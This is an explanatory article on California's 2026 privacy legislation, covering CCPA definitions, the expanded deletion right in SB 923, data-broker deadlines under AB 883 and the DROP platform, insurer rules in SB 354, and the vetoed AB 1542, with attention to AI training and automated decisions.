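# California's 2026 privacy bills and their effect on AI and automated data use

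## What did California privacy law require before the 2026 bills?

The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 (CCPA) is California's general privacy law for businesses. It gives residents rights over the information that companies hold about them and limits what those companies may do with it. In the session that ended on August 31, 2026, lawmakers passed a group of privacy bills that amend the CCPA or add to the laws around it. Several change an existing CCPA right or definition. The bills matter for AI because companies train AI systems on personal data and use software to make decisions about people.

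California voters added a right to privacy to the state constitution in 1972, but for decades it did not let people find out what a company had collected about them or stop the company from selling it. According to the findings that open the *Text of the California Privacy Rights Act*, more than 629,000 voters signed petitions to put a consumer privacy measure on the 2018 ballot. The Legislature responded by passing its own law, *AB 375*, which Governor Jerry Brown signed on June 28, 2018. The rights it created took effect on January 1, 2020.

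By then the law's supporters were already worried about it, because legislators had considered many amendments in 2019, some of which would have weakened it. The supporters took a second measure to voters, Proposition 24, also called the California Privacy Rights Act, which passed on November 3, 2020. It rewrote much of the CCPA without replacing it, so the older name survives. The California Secretary of State's *Official Voter Information Guide* (2020) lists the main additions as rights to correct data, to stop companies from sharing it and to limit the use of sensitive data, and a new regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency, now known as CalPrivacy.

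Some privacy advocates opposed the measure, arguing in the same guide that it allowed "pay for privacy" schemes and made workers wait years to learn what their employers collected. That wait ended on January 1, 2023, when most of Proposition 24 took effect. An exemption for employment data had expired the day before, so employees and job applicants now have the same rights as customers.

### What counts as personal information

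The key definitions are in section 1798.140 of the state's Civil Code, which the compliance firm Prighter reprints as in force since January 2025. Personal information is information that identifies, relates to or describes a particular consumer or household, or that someone could reasonably link to one, directly or indirectly. A "consumer" is any California resident, whether or not they have bought anything.

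Under the statute, information can be personal without a name attached. An IP address, a browsing history, a list of purchases or a voice recording can qualify. A company's guesses about someone can also qualify if it draws them from such data to build a profile of the person's preferences, attitudes or abilities. Personal information can be in any format, and the statute's examples include "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". Under that wording, a trained model can itself contain personal information, as can the files used to train it. The definition excludes aggregate data. It also excludes data that a business has stripped of identifying links, provided that the business publicly commits not to restore them.

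Sensitive personal information is a listed subset:

- social security, driver's licence, state identification card and passport numbers, and account details together with the password or code that opens the account;
- precise geolocation, meaning data that places a person within a circle of 1,850 feet in radius (about 560 metres);
- racial or ethnic origin, citizenship or immigration status, religious or philosophical beliefs, and union membership;
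- the contents of mail, email and text messages, unless the business is the intended recipient;
- genetic data, and neural data, which comes from measuring activity in the nervous system;
- biometric information that a business processes to identify someone, and information about health, sex life or sexual orientation.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), in force since January 1, 2026, expand the definition of sensitive personal information to include the personal information of anyone the business knows is under 16. A business that willfully disregards a child's age is treated as knowing it.

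A large exception cuts across both definitions. "Publicly available" information is neither personal nor sensitive under the CCPA, whatever it reveals. The term has three limbs, and information needs to meet only one of them:

1. It lawfully comes from federal, state or local government records.
2. The business has a reasonable basis to believe that the consumer, or widely distributed media, lawfully made it available to the general public.
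3. A person to whom the consumer disclosed it has made it available, and the consumer had not restricted it to a specific audience.

A property deed meets the first test, and a public social media post will usually meet the second. The third could cover a story that someone tells an acquaintance without limiting who may hear it, if the acquaintance then posts it online. Biometric information that a business collects without the person's knowledge never counts as publicly available. The CCPA separately excludes truthful, lawfully obtained information on a matter of public concern.

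The 2018 Act had been much stricter here, since its definition covered only government records. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in *Consumer privacy requests* (2026), an analysis of one of the year's bills, that the third limb lets businesses keep any data they scrape from the internet. That reading seems too broad, because a post that its author limited to friends would not qualify. It may also focus on the wrong limb, since the second already covers material that people posted publicly themselves, which is much of what scrapers collect. The California Legislature's *SB 435* (2025) would have deleted the third limb, but a committee held the bill in August 2026 and all three limbs remain law.

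### Selling, sharing and the firms that receive data

Under the CCPA, a business sells personal information when it passes it to a third party "for monetary or other valuable consideration". A shop that hands over customer records in return for free analytics software may therefore be selling them, even though no money changes hands. "Sharing" has a narrower meaning than in ordinary speech. It means passing information to a third party for advertising based on a person's activity across different businesses, sites or apps, with or without payment.

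Both definitions depend on who receives the data. A service provider, such as a payroll company, processes information on a business's behalf. A contractor, such as an outside auditor, is a person to whom the business makes information available for a business purpose. Each must sign a contract that forbids it to sell or share the information or use it for purposes outside the contract, and that restricts combining it with data from other sources. A contractor must also certify that it understands these limits. A third party is anyone other than a service provider, a contractor or the business the consumer is deliberately dealing with. An online shop that gives a customer's address to a delivery firm under such a contract has not sold the address. If the shop passes the customer's purchase history to an advertising network for targeting on other websites, it has shared personal information,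 and the customer can object.

A disclosure does not count as selling or sharing under the CCPA when the consumer directs the business to make it, or when the business uses an identifier to alert others that the consumer has opted out or has limited the use of sensitive data. The same is true when customer data passes to a new owner in a merger, acquisition or bankruptcy, as long as the new owner uses the data consistently with the CCPA.

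### The consumer's rights

The rights as they stood before the 2026 bills appear below, each with an invented example.

| Right | What a resident can require | Example |
|---|---|---|
| To know | Disclosure of the information a business has collected, its sources, its purposes and the kinds of firms that received it | A shopper asks a supermarket for everything in her loyalty-card file |
| To delete | Erasure of information that the business collected from that person | A runner closes his account with a fitness app and asks it to erase his logged workouts |
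| To correct | Reasonable efforts to fix inaccurate information | A customer tells an online shop that it has her date of birth wrong |
| To opt out of sale and sharing | An end to both | A reader uses a news site's "Do Not Sell or Share My Personal Information" link |
| To limit the use of sensitive information | Use only for the service requested and a few other permitted purposes | A user tells a weather app to use his precise location for forecasts and not for advertising |

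According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, a business has 45 days to answer a request to know, delete or correct personal information, and can take another 45 if it notifies the person. It has 15 business days to act on a request to opt out of the sale or sharing of personal information, or to limit the use of sensitive personal information. It may not penalise anyone for using these rights. People can also opt out by setting their browser to send every site an automatic signal, such as the Global Privacy Control, which businesses must honour.

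The deletion right covered only data a business had collected from the consumer, not data it had bought or gathered elsewhere. A retailer could erase a customer's order history but keep a demographic profile it had purchased about them. SB 923, one of the 2026 bills, sought to close this gap. Other exceptions let a business keep data it needs, for example, to complete a transaction or meet a legal duty.

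The rights over selling and over sensitive data are also weak because adults have to invoke them. A business may sell a person's information until that person objects. According to the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *Sensitive personal information* (2026), this includes even immigration status and exact location. The law requires permission first only for children. A business that knows a consumer is under 16 may not sell or share the child's information without permission, which a parent must give if the child is under 13. The right to limit also does not apply to sensitive information that a business collects or processes without the aim of inferring characteristics about the person.

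A business has some duties even when no one makes a request. It must tell people at or before collection what it gathers and why. Its collection and use must also be reasonably necessary and proportionate to a purpose that consumers would expect, or to another disclosed purpose compatible with the context. Anything beyond that needs consent. CalPrivacy's regulations give the example of a flashlight app, whose users would not expect it to collect their location. Another example, relevant to AI development even before any of the 2026 bills passed, is a company that stores people's files in the cloud and then uses them to develop an unrelated facial recognition service. The regulations treat the link between those two purposes as weak, which counts against the company.

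### Which businesses must comply

The CCPA applies to a for-profit business that does business in California, collects residents' personal information (or has others collect it) and decides why and how to process it. The business must also meet at least one of three tests:

- its gross revenue in the preceding calendar year exceeded $26.625 million;
- it buys, sells or shares the personal information of 100,000 or more residents or households a year;
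- it earns at least half of its annual revenue from selling or sharing residents' personal information.

The statute still lists the revenue figure as $25 million, subject to adjustment for inflation, and that number appears in documents as recent as the Assembly committee's June 2026 analysis. CalPrivacy announced the higher amount in December 2024, according to the law firm Orrick's *California Privacy Protection Agency increases fines and penalties for 2025* (2024). Adjustments come in odd-numbered years, according to another firm, Jackson Lewis, so the next is due in January 2027.

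Most small firms fall below all three thresholds. Proposition 24 raised the second from 50,000 consumers, households or devices to 100,000 consumers or households. Collecting data alone does not count towards this second threshold, so a start-up with modest revenue could gather information on millions of Californians from the open web and stay outside the CCPA, as long as it did not buy, sell or share enough of it to be covered. But a small app that passes 100,000 users' data to advertising networks is covered.

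The CCPA also does not cover government agencies or most non-profits. The Assembly committee's staff considered this a loophole and named the College Board and OpenAI as examples. OpenAI is a doubtful example because, although its foundation is a non-profit, a for-profit company runs its products. The foundation itself could also be covered, since the CCPA applies to an entity that controls a covered business if the two share a brand and consumers' data.

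### How the Legislature may amend the law

Under California's constitution, legislators cannot change a law that voters passed by initiative unless the initiative lets them or the voters approve the change. Proposition 24 lets them amend it with a majority of each house and the governor's signature, provided that the amendment is "consistent with and further[s] the purpose and intent" of the measure. Its stated purpose is to further protect consumers' rights, including the constitutional right of privacy. The initiative prevails over conflicting legislation. The Assembly committee's staff summarized the effect by calling the CCPA "a floor and not a ceiling".

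This is why bills that amend the CCPA end with a short declaration that they further the purposes and intent of the 2020 Act. SB 923 has one, according to the bill digest that CalMatters publishes, and so did the unsuccessful SB 435. The declaration records the Legislature's opinion, but a court could still apply the test itself if someone challenged the amendment.

The condition also affects bills in committee. Business groups asked for a change to SB 923 that would let companies satisfy some deletion requests by opting the person out of certain uses of the data instead of deleting it. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection objected that voters had given people both rights, and that letting one replace the other would not further the initiative's intent. Other disputes are harder to settle from the purpose clause, because its guiding principles also call for "attention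 to the impact on business and innovation" and describe a consumer who can "knowingly and freely negotiate" over data. Someone who opposes an outright ban on a use of data can argue that the ban takes away a choice voters meant people to have.

### CalPrivacy and the Delete Act

CalPrivacy writes the regulations under the CCPA and enforces the law through its own administrative proceedings, while the Attorney General can bring civil cases. The agency is governed by a five-member board. The governor appoints two members, including the chair, and the Attorney General, the Senate Rules Committee and the Speaker of the Assembly appoint one each. The agency's current regulations cover automated decision-making technology (ADMT), which replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and businesses must meet those requirements by January 1, 2027. The agency also sponsored SB 923, and its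 deputy director of policy recommended that the board support AB 1542, which would ban selling or sharing sensitive information (Mahoney, 2026, *Legislative Update and Authorization of Agency Positions on Pending Legislation*).

CalPrivacy also enforces the Delete Act, a 2023 law aimed at data brokers. A data broker is a business that knowingly collects and sells personal information about people with whom it has no direct relationship. The CCPA's deletion right barely applied to brokers because it covers only information collected from the consumer, and brokers get their data from other companies. The Delete Act lets residents send a single deletion request to every registered broker through a state platform called DROP. Residents have been able to file requests since January 1, 2026, and brokers have had to act on them since August 1.

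## Which privacy bills passed in 2026, and which became law?

The California Legislature passed eleven main bills in 2026 on how businesses may handle personal data, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed ten of them. He vetoed AB 1542, which would have banned businesses from selling or sharing sensitive personal information. A separate bill, AB 2564, would have banned surveillance pricing (setting customised prices from personal information gathered by electronic surveillance), but it also failed.

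### How the session ended

The Legislature works in two-year sessions, so a bill that stalls in the first year can move again in the second. At least two of the eleven bills, SB 354 on insurers and AB 883 on data brokers, date from February 2025. Both houses must pass a bill, and if the second house changes it, the first must vote to accept the changes. Many of these votes come in the last days of August.

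SB 354 took more than a year to pass both houses. According to LegiScan's *CA SB354* (2026), the Senate passed it 28 to 10 in June 2025, but it made no progress in the Assembly until April 2026. Two Assembly committees approved it in June and July. On August 5, the Appropriations Committee placed it on the suspense file, where the committee holds bills that would cost the state money until it decides on them together, and released it on August 13. The Assembly passed it 59 to 16 on August 27, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 30 to 10 the next day.

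Legislators passed dozens of AI and privacy bills on August 31, the last day of the session, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Some of the most important privacy bills had cleared the Legislature earlier, including SB 354, AB 883 and SB 923. AB 883 passed the Assembly on August 27, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2026). SB 923, on deletion, had its final Senate vote the same day.

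Newsom then had until September 30 to decide on hundreds of bills, as Jefferson Public Radio's *California lawmakers conclude the legislative session. Here’s what they passed* (2026) reported. Any bill that he neither signed nor vetoed by then would become law without his signature. A governor who wants to stop a bill therefore has to veto it. (A US president, by contrast, can sometimes kill a bill by leaving it unsigned after Congress adjourns.)

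Newsom signed some of the bills before the deadline. He signed the two children's bills, AB 1709 and AB 2246, on September 10; the bills on deletion, data brokers and insurers on September 27; and the three workplace bills on September 30.

### The outcome of each bill

A name in brackets is the bill's author.

| Bill | Subject | Outcome | Effective date |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 923 (Becker) | Deleting data that a business obtained from others | Signed September 27 | January 1, 2027 |
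| AB 883 (Lowenthal) | Deletion deadlines for data brokers | Signed September 27 | January 1, 2027; some parts July 1, 2027 |
| AB 1542 | Ban on selling or sharing sensitive personal information | Vetoed by September 30 | None |
| SB 690 | Limits on private lawsuits over website tracking | Signed by September 30 | January 1, 2027 |
| AB 2561 | Protection for users' privacy settings | Signed by September 30 | January 1, 2027 |
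| AB 2246 | Design of online services that children use | Signed September 10 | January 1, 2027 (default) |
| AB 1709 | Addictive features for users under 16 | Signed September 10 | January 1, 2027 (default) |
| SB 354 (Limón) | Insurers' use of personal information | Signed September 27 | July 1, 2028 |
| SB 947 (McNerney) | Automated decisions about discipline and dismissal | Signed September 30 | July 1, 2027 |
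| AB 1883 (Bryan) | Workplace surveillance tools, including emotion recognition | Signed September 30 | January 1, 2027 (default) |
| AB 1331 (Elhawary) | Workplace surveillance, including in bathrooms | Signed September 30 | January 1, 2027 (default) |

Official records confirm six of the signatures. The legislative histories of SB 354, SB 923 and AB 883 all end on September 27, with either the governor's approval or the Secretary of State's filing. The filing follows approval and makes the bill a numbered chapter of the year's laws. AB 883 also appears in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues legislative update 9.27.2026* (2026). The governor's office announced the three workplace bills in *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026).

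The evidence for the other five bills comes from law firms. Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026), updated October 14, lists AB 1542 as vetoed and the other four as signed. It gives no dates, so the table shows only the deadline for AB 1542, SB 690 and AB 2561. The September 10 date for the two children's bills comes from WilmerHale, which also treats SB 690 as law.

Bills marked "default" take effect on January 1 of the next year, which is California's general rule for laws that don't specify another date. Individual duties within those four laws may start later.

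Many summaries of the session were written before the governor acted. For example, Venable's *State Quick Hits* gives AB 1542 a start date of January 1, 2027, if signed. Businesses that began preparing for that bill's ban no longer have to comply with it, but the CCPA's existing rules on sensitive information still apply.

The children's design bill is AB 2246, the number given by the law firms Frankfurt Kurnit and Wiley. WilmerHale calls it AB 226, which appears to be a typing error, since all three firms describe a bill that repeals and replaces the California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, an earlier law on online services for children.

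### Why counts of the session differ

California has no official list of the year's "privacy bills" or "AI bills", so each count depends on what its author chose to include. Wiley's *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026) covers 26 bills, 19 under AI and seven under privacy. Frankfurt Kurnit covers 13, including the same seven privacy bills, and Venable covers nine. None of these lists is complete, and Wiley describes its own as a selection of "key" bills.

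The line between privacy and AI is also unclear. Wiley puts all three workplace bills under AI, but AB 1331 restricts surveillance tools whether or not they use AI. A camera in a staff bathroom is a privacy problem even if no software analyses the footage. SB 354, a long privacy law, is easy to miss because the bill-tracking service GovBuddy files it under insurance, and neither Wiley nor Frankfurt Kurnit includes it.

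The totals depend heavily on which bills are counted and how they are classified. Adding SB 354 to Wiley's list makes 27 bills, 8 on privacy and 19 on AI. Counting the three workplace bills as privacy bills instead of AI bills changes the split to 11 on privacy, which are the bills in the table above, and 16 on AI. Classifying every bill on Wiley's original list as an AI bill would give 26 AI bills.

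A count from early September covers bills that the Legislature passed, including AB 1542, so a count of new laws has to leave out any that the governor vetoed.

### SB 354 and insurers' use of personal information

SB 354 replaces the Insurance Information and Privacy Protection Act, California's separate privacy law for insurance, with a new version under the same name. The bill's findings, which GovBuddy's *SB 354* (2026) reproduces, describe the state's insurance privacy laws as decades out of date, with the last ones adopted in 1980 and 2002. From July 1, 2028, the new rules will cover insurers, agents, brokers, reinsurers and companies that handle data for them. They apply to insurance for personal, family or household purposes, such as a car or home policy, but not to title insurance.

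An insurer must generally give people a stand-alone privacy notice within 21 days of first collecting their information. It must also send existing customers a notice every year, which can be shorter if the insurer's practices have not changed and it shares no information in ways that require consent or a chance to opt out. The full notice must explain what kinds of information the insurer handles, where it gets the information, why it uses it and who may receive it.

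The rules on consent depend on why the insurer wants to share the information:

- **No consent:** sharing that is reasonably necessary for an insurance transaction, such as setting a premium or paying a claim.
- **A chance to opt out:** joint marketing with a bank, for example, or most other sharing with companies in the same corporate group.
- **Consent in advance:** sharing for outside research, for marketing that the law does not otherwise allow, or for most other purposes unrelated to insurance.

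Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent, and people can withdraw their consent later.

SB 354 also bans insurers from selling personal information, with exceptions that include permitted joint marketing and disclosures to companies in the same group. The ban covers more kinds of data than AB 1542, which would have banned businesses in general from selling only sensitive information. Newsom vetoed AB 1542 in the same month that he signed SB 354.

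The bill allows insurers to use sensitive information for purposes other than providing the product a customer requested, as long as they disclose those purposes and let the customer opt out. This protection is weaker than the bill's introduction suggests, because the findings there state that insurers will use such information only to provide the requested product.

Insurers may keep personal information only as long as they reasonably need it for a permitted purpose, and they must have a written retention policy. From 2032 they must review their records at least every three years and delete or de-identify what they no longer need. Older computer systems that cannot delete one person's data separately have an exemption, which ends seven years after the law starts unless the system has no physical connection to the internet.

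Other rules cover "adverse underwriting decisions", which include refusing or ending coverage, or charging more for a home or car policy because the insurer's information differs from what the customer supplied. If an insurer refuses, cancels or declines to renew most home, car or individual life and health policies, it must give its specific reasons in writing at the time. In other cases it can instead tell people that they may ask for the reasons. People can also request the information behind the decision and the names of the institutions that supplied it, and the insurer has 21 business days to answer. The rules make exceptions for suspected fraud and set special procedures for medical information.

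These duties apply whether a person or a computer model made the decision. If a model raised someone's premium because of a record from an outside company, the customer could find out which record it was and where it came from, and ask for a correction. But customers have no general right to keep their data out of the model's development. SB 354 lets insurers use personal information without consent to develop pricing models and test underwriting algorithms, if the use is reasonably necessary and proportionate and follows insurance-rate and anti-discrimination laws.

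The state's Insurance Commissioner, not CalPrivacy, will enforce the new rules. Penalties start at $5,000 per violation, up to $1 million for multiple violations. They are higher for anyone who breaks an order to stop. Customers can also sue for actual losses if an insurer unlawfully discloses their information.

SB 354 overrides state privacy laws that conflict with it. This could cause a dispute where its protections are weaker than the CCPA's, since Proposition 24 takes precedence.

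### What happened to SB 1106

SB 1106 began as a short amendment to the Delete Act, which required data brokers to check DROP, the state's deletion platform, at least once every 45 days. Senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced the bill in February 2026 to shorten that interval to 30 days. In May, a CalPrivacy (2026) memo still described it as a data-broker bill.

In June, Cabaldon replaced the whole text of SB 1106 with a proposal on agentic AI, meaning systems that can break a goal into steps and carry them out, for instance by running code or making purchases. The new version would have added these systems to the state's inventory of high-risk automated decision systems and to its analysis of threats to critical infrastructure (CalMatters, *SB 1106*, 2026). The Assembly Appropriations Committee held the bill on August 13, the same day it advanced SB 354, and SB 1106 lapsed when the session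 ended.

The 30-day deadline originally in SB 1106 became law through AB 883. Lawmakers amended AB 883 twice in June, so they may have moved the deadline there when they changed the subject of SB 1106. GovBuddy's *SB 1106* (2026) still describes the original broker proposal, so a reader who saw only that page could wrongly conclude that the shorter deadline had failed.

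## What personal data can people now have deleted?

Until the end of 2026, Californians can make a business delete only the personal information it collected from them. From January 1, 2027, SB 923 extends this right to information the business obtained elsewhere, for instance by buying it from a data broker. A second law, AB 883, gives brokers less time to delete people's data after a request through DROP, the state's deletion platform.

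SB 923 applies to every business covered by the CCPA, but a person has to ask each one separately. A DROP request goes to every registered data broker at once, but to no other companies. Someone who wants a purchased profile deleted may therefore need to use DROP for the broker's copy and send an SB 923 request to the shop that bought the other copy.

### The new wording of the right

The main change in SB 923 is that people can request deletion of any personal information that a business has collected "from or about the consumer" (final text, CalMatters, 2026). The old wording covered only information collected "from" the consumer. TechEquity Action, an advocacy group, told the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee (2026) that businesses and brokers could therefore refuse a request by saying that they had obtained the data from a third party.

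Delaware, Indiana, Maryland and New Jersey already have the broader right, according to CalPrivacy's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026). The agency argues that companies that already delete everything in those states will have no new burden. A company that operates mainly in California, though, may have to track down its purchased data for the first time. But even under the old rule, a business that wanted to keep its purchased data had to know where each item came from. Oakland Privacy, which also supported the bill, argued that deleting everything would be quicker than sorting a file by source.

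SB 923 does not change the definition of personal information, so publicly available information stays outside the right to delete. (SB 435, which would have narrowed that exception, failed.)

### How a request works

A request under the new law goes through these steps:

1. **The request.** The consumer asks the business to delete their personal information. The business cannot charge for this.
2. **Verification.** The business checks that the request really comes from that person. Its checks must be reasonable given the kind of data involved. It cannot make anyone open an account, but it can require people who already have one to use it.
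3. **The deadline.** The usual 45 days start when the business receives the request and include the time it spends on verification. It can use the 45-day extension only once, and must tell the consumer before the first 45 days are over.
4. **Deletion.** The business removes the information from its own records, apart from anything that an exception lets it keep.
5. **Notices.** The business tells its service providers and contractors to delete the information as well. It must also notify every third party to which it sold or shared the information, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

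If a business receives a request on January 4, 2027, for example, it has until February 18 to comply, or until April 4 with an extension.

Service providers have to pass an instruction to delete data on to their own subcontractors, but they do not have to act on a request that comes directly from a consumer. For example, if a shop's customer asks the cloud firm that stores the shop's files to delete their data, the firm does not have to do so until the shop tells it to.

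The notices go only to companies that received data from the business. A retailer does not have to tell the broker that sold it a customer's income data, so the broker can keep its own copy and sell it again until the customer uses DROP.

### What a business may keep

A retailer that buys a new file from a broker every month could easily add back a person it had recently deleted. SB 923 therefore allows a business that obtained data from another source to keep a record of the deletion request and the minimum data needed to keep the person's information deleted. It cannot use this data for anything else. CalPrivacy calls this a suppression list. A retailer might keep a customer's email address on the list, check each new file against it and discard any match.

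The text does not expressly forbid a business from acquiring the same information again. A business complies by keeping the record and the minimum data so that the information stays deleted. A business that kept a suppression list but never checked new files against it would have trouble showing that it had met that purpose. The Delete Act is clearer for data brokers, who must repeat the deletion at regular intervals.

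SB 923 also leaves in place eight exceptions to the right to delete. A business, or a service provider or contractor working for it, may keep information that it reasonably needs to:

1. complete a transaction, honour a warranty or product recall, perform a contract with the consumer, or supply something that the consumer requested or would reasonably expect;
2. help ensure security and integrity, as far as the use is necessary and proportionate;
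3. find and repair errors that impair existing functions;
4. exercise free speech or another legal right, or protect another consumer's free speech;
5. comply with the California Electronic Communications Privacy Act, which governs when government agencies can obtain electronic data;
6. carry out public or peer-reviewed research, if deletion would probably make the research impossible or seriously impair it and the consumer has given informed consent;
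7. use the information only internally, in ways that match the consumer's expectations and the context in which they provided it;
8. comply with a legal obligation.

A shop could keep the address for an undelivered order, or sales records that tax law requires. A bank could keep information that helps it detect fraud. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) listed the breadth of these exemptions among the loopholes that would remain after SB 923.

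The seventh exception is the vaguest, and companies may try to use it for a wide range of internal analysis. But it depends on the context in which the consumer provided the information, and a customer never provided the income figure that a retailer bought from a broker. A business therefore has a better argument for keeping its own records of a customer's purchases than for keeping data it bought from a broker.

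### An example: three items in a retailer's file

Suppose a retailer holds an email address a customer gave it, an estimate of her income it bought from a broker, and a score it calculated to predict how much she will spend. She asks the retailer to delete everything, and none of the eight exceptions applies.

| Item | Request before January 1, 2027 | Request from January 1, 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Email address from the customer | Must go | Must go, except as the minimum data on a suppression list |
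| Income estimate from a broker | May stay | Must go |
| Score that the retailer inferred | Probably may stay | Probably must go, but the text leaves room for dispute |

The new right also covers information that the retailer already held before 2027, because SB 923 sets no cut-off based on when a business collected it. If the retailer refuses in December 2026 to delete the income estimate, the customer can ask again in January 2027. By contrast, when a customer uses the right to know to request information from more than 12 months ago, the right covers only information collected on or after January 1, 2022.

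A retailer could argue that it does not have to delete the score because it never collected it from anyone. An inference that a company draws about someone to build a profile is personal information under the CCPA, but the right to delete covers only information that the business has "collected". The CCPA defines collecting as buying, renting, gathering, obtaining, receiving or accessing personal information by any means, including by observing a person's behaviour, and does not mention creating new information.

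The retailer could also note that the same section uses broader wording for service providers, which must delete information they "collected, used, processed, or retained" when a business directs them to. Legislators could have used those words for the business too if they had wanted to include scores. The Delete Act is also broader, since it applies to personal information "held by" a broker, which would include the broker's own scores.

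Evidence of the Legislature's intent supports the customer. SB 923's findings state that the right should apply to all personal information about the consumer, "regardless of source". Senator Josh Becker, the bill's author, told the Senate and Assembly privacy committees that it would cover all personal information a business holds about a person. The narrow reading also leads to an odd result. If the retailer had paid an analytics firm to calculate the score, the firm would have to delete it on the retailer's instruction, yet the retailer could keep an identical score it had calculated itself.

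The broader reading is therefore the better one, although neither CalPrivacy's announcement nor the findings mention inferred scores by name. The dispute may matter less in practice than it seems. A score is useful to the retailer only if it can connect it to the customer, and it would have to delete the email address that makes the connection. It could keep the address on a suppression list, but could not use that list to look up her score. (Whether a request also reaches the model that produced the score is a separate question about AI training.)

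### Web forms for online-only businesses

Most businesses must give people at least two ways to send requests to know, correct or delete, including a toll-free phone number. A business that operates exclusively online and has a direct relationship with the consumer has needed to provide only an email address. From January 1, 2027, it must also offer an online method, such as a web form or portal, but it still does not need a phone line.

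The lighter duty does not apply to an online-only company that has no direct relationship with the people whose data it collects, so a typical data broker must also offer a toll-free number.

CalPrivacy argued that forms would help people who are unsure what to write and give businesses the details they need at the start. The CCPA already required any business with a website to accept requests through the site, so an online-only business arguably had to offer more than an email address even before SB 923. The bill's author and CalPrivacy both treated the email address as enough under the old law, and the new wording removes that doubt.

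### The changes that businesses wanted

A coalition that included the California Chamber of Commerce, the California Bankers Association and the trade group TechNet opposed SB 923 unless its author made two changes.

The first was the opt-out alternative to deletion, which the Assembly committee's staff rejected as contrary to what voters had approved. The coalition pointed out that Virginia's privacy law allows this option. It argued that California needed the same language so that companies could handle large numbers of requests and still meet their duties on fraud, security and legal compliance. This argument is weakened by the existing exceptions, which already cover security and legal obligations.

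Second, the coalition wanted to let online-only businesses offer either an email address or a web form. It argued that criminals harvest public addresses for phishing, and that AI now lets them write convincing, targeted messages in large numbers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that the law already required an email address, and that a choice between the two would let businesses continue to offer only that.

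The staff were right about the effect of the coalition's wording, but their reply did not address the security risk. Legislators could have met both concerns by requiring a web form and making the email address optional. The final law requires both a web form and an email address, and it does not include the opt-out alternative.

### How DROP works

A DROP request is free, and the person can exclude particular brokers from it. CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026) describes two steps for the consumer. First, the state Department of Technology's California Identity Gateway checks that the person lives in California, and DROP stores only the result. The person then enters details that brokers are likely to have on file, such as a name, phone number and email address, and can add a phone's advertising ID or a car's identification number.

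DROP immediately hashes these details, converting each one into a scrambled code. The same email address always produces the same code, so each broker can hash its own records the same way and look for matches. The broker learns whose data to delete without receiving a list of everyone who signed up. If a broker has only an old email address for someone, it will not find that person unless they enter that address. CalPrivacy therefore encourages people to add more identifiers, which they can also do later.

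Brokers report the outcome of each request to DROP, where the person can see one of five statuses:

- **Deleted:** the broker found a match and erased the data.
- **Opted out:** the broker found a possible match but could not verify it, so it must stop selling or sharing the data instead. This can happen when one phone number matches several people, as Mondaq's *California Data Broker Registration Deadline Arrives Jan. 31* explains.
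- **Exempt:** the broker has data that the Delete Act lets it keep.
- **Record not found:** the broker found no match.
- **Pending:** the broker has not yet reported a result.

Brokers can keep some data, including data that the person gave them directly, publicly available data and data that falls under one of the CCPA's eight exceptions. A broker that relies on one of those exceptions can use the data only for the purpose that exception allows, and never for marketing. The Delete Act also excludes companies to the extent that certain federal laws on credit reporting and financial privacy cover them. A credit bureau can therefore keep a person's credit file, though it may have to delete data from a separate marketing business.

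After a broker deletes a person's data in response to a request, it must keep deleting any new information it acquires about that person, and it cannot sell or share that information unless an exemption applies or the person changes the request.

### The cut from 45 to 30 days

When brokers began processing requests on August 1, 2026, they had to check DROP at least every 45 days and complete each deletion within 45 days of receiving the request. AB 883 changes both periods, and the interval for repeating deletions, to 30 days. In LegiScan's copy of the final text, a person must still wait 45 days before altering a request.

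CalPrivacy tells residents that results can take up to 90 days. That appears to be the longest a broker can wait before checking DROP plus the longest it can then take to act. By the same calculation, the maximum under AB 883 would be 60 days.

The Consumer Data Industry Association, which represents data companies, objected that legislators had originally chosen 45 days to match the CCPA. The two periods will differ from January 2027, since an ordinary business will still have 45 days to answer a deletion request. But DROP requests also differ from ordinary ones, because the state has already checked residency before a request reaches a broker, and the request arrives in a standard format.

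AB 883 gives no separate start date for the shorter periods. It requires brokers to check DROP every 30 days "Beginning August 1, 2026", but that date had passed before the governor signed the bill. The date seems to be left over from the earlier law, where AB 883 changed only the number of days. The state's default start date of January 1, 2027 therefore applies, so brokers have 45 days until the end of 2026 and 30 days from then on. AB 883 has no transition rule for requests received in December, so the safer course is to finish those within 30 days too.

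### Elected officials and judges

AB 883 was originally a bill to protect public officials, and earlier versions gave them a faster deletion process than everyone else. The law that Newsom signed dropped that process, but some summaries still describe it. Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation End of Session Check-In* mentions "expedited deletion requirements for certain public officials", and the introduction to GovBuddy's *AB 883* (2026) refers to a five-day deadline. The final text on the same GovBuddy page contains neither, and the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 883* (2026) shows a single 30-day period.

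The bill's supporters pointed to attacks on officials at their homes. In 2020 a lawyer found a federal judge's address online and killed the judge's son, Daniel Anderl, in New Jersey. In June 2025 a gunman killed the Minnesota legislator Melissa Hortman and her husband, and wounded another legislator and his wife. Police found the names of 11 registered data brokers in the suspect's car, according to a Politico report that the Senate Judiciary Committee (2026) cited in its analysis of AB 883.

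In its April 2026 form, the bill gave brokers five days to delete an official's data. The Secretary of State and the Judicial Council, which sets policy for the state's courts, would have sent CalPrivacy lists of officials and judges, and the agency would have filed requests on their behalf. CalPrivacy's staff asked for three changes, which Mahoney set out in a memo to the board:

- **At least a year's delay**, because the agency would have to redesign DROP to handle a five-day process and had no budget for it.
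- **Use of DROP's existing protections**, because agencies would otherwise pass around unhashed personal data before it reached the platform.
- **A different body to confirm who wanted to take part**, because CalPrivacy would have to contact about 25,000 people.

By early June, the deadline had changed to ten days and the start date to July 1, 2027, but the lists remained. According to an analysis for the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee (2026), a single breach of the lists could expose the details of every elected official and judge.

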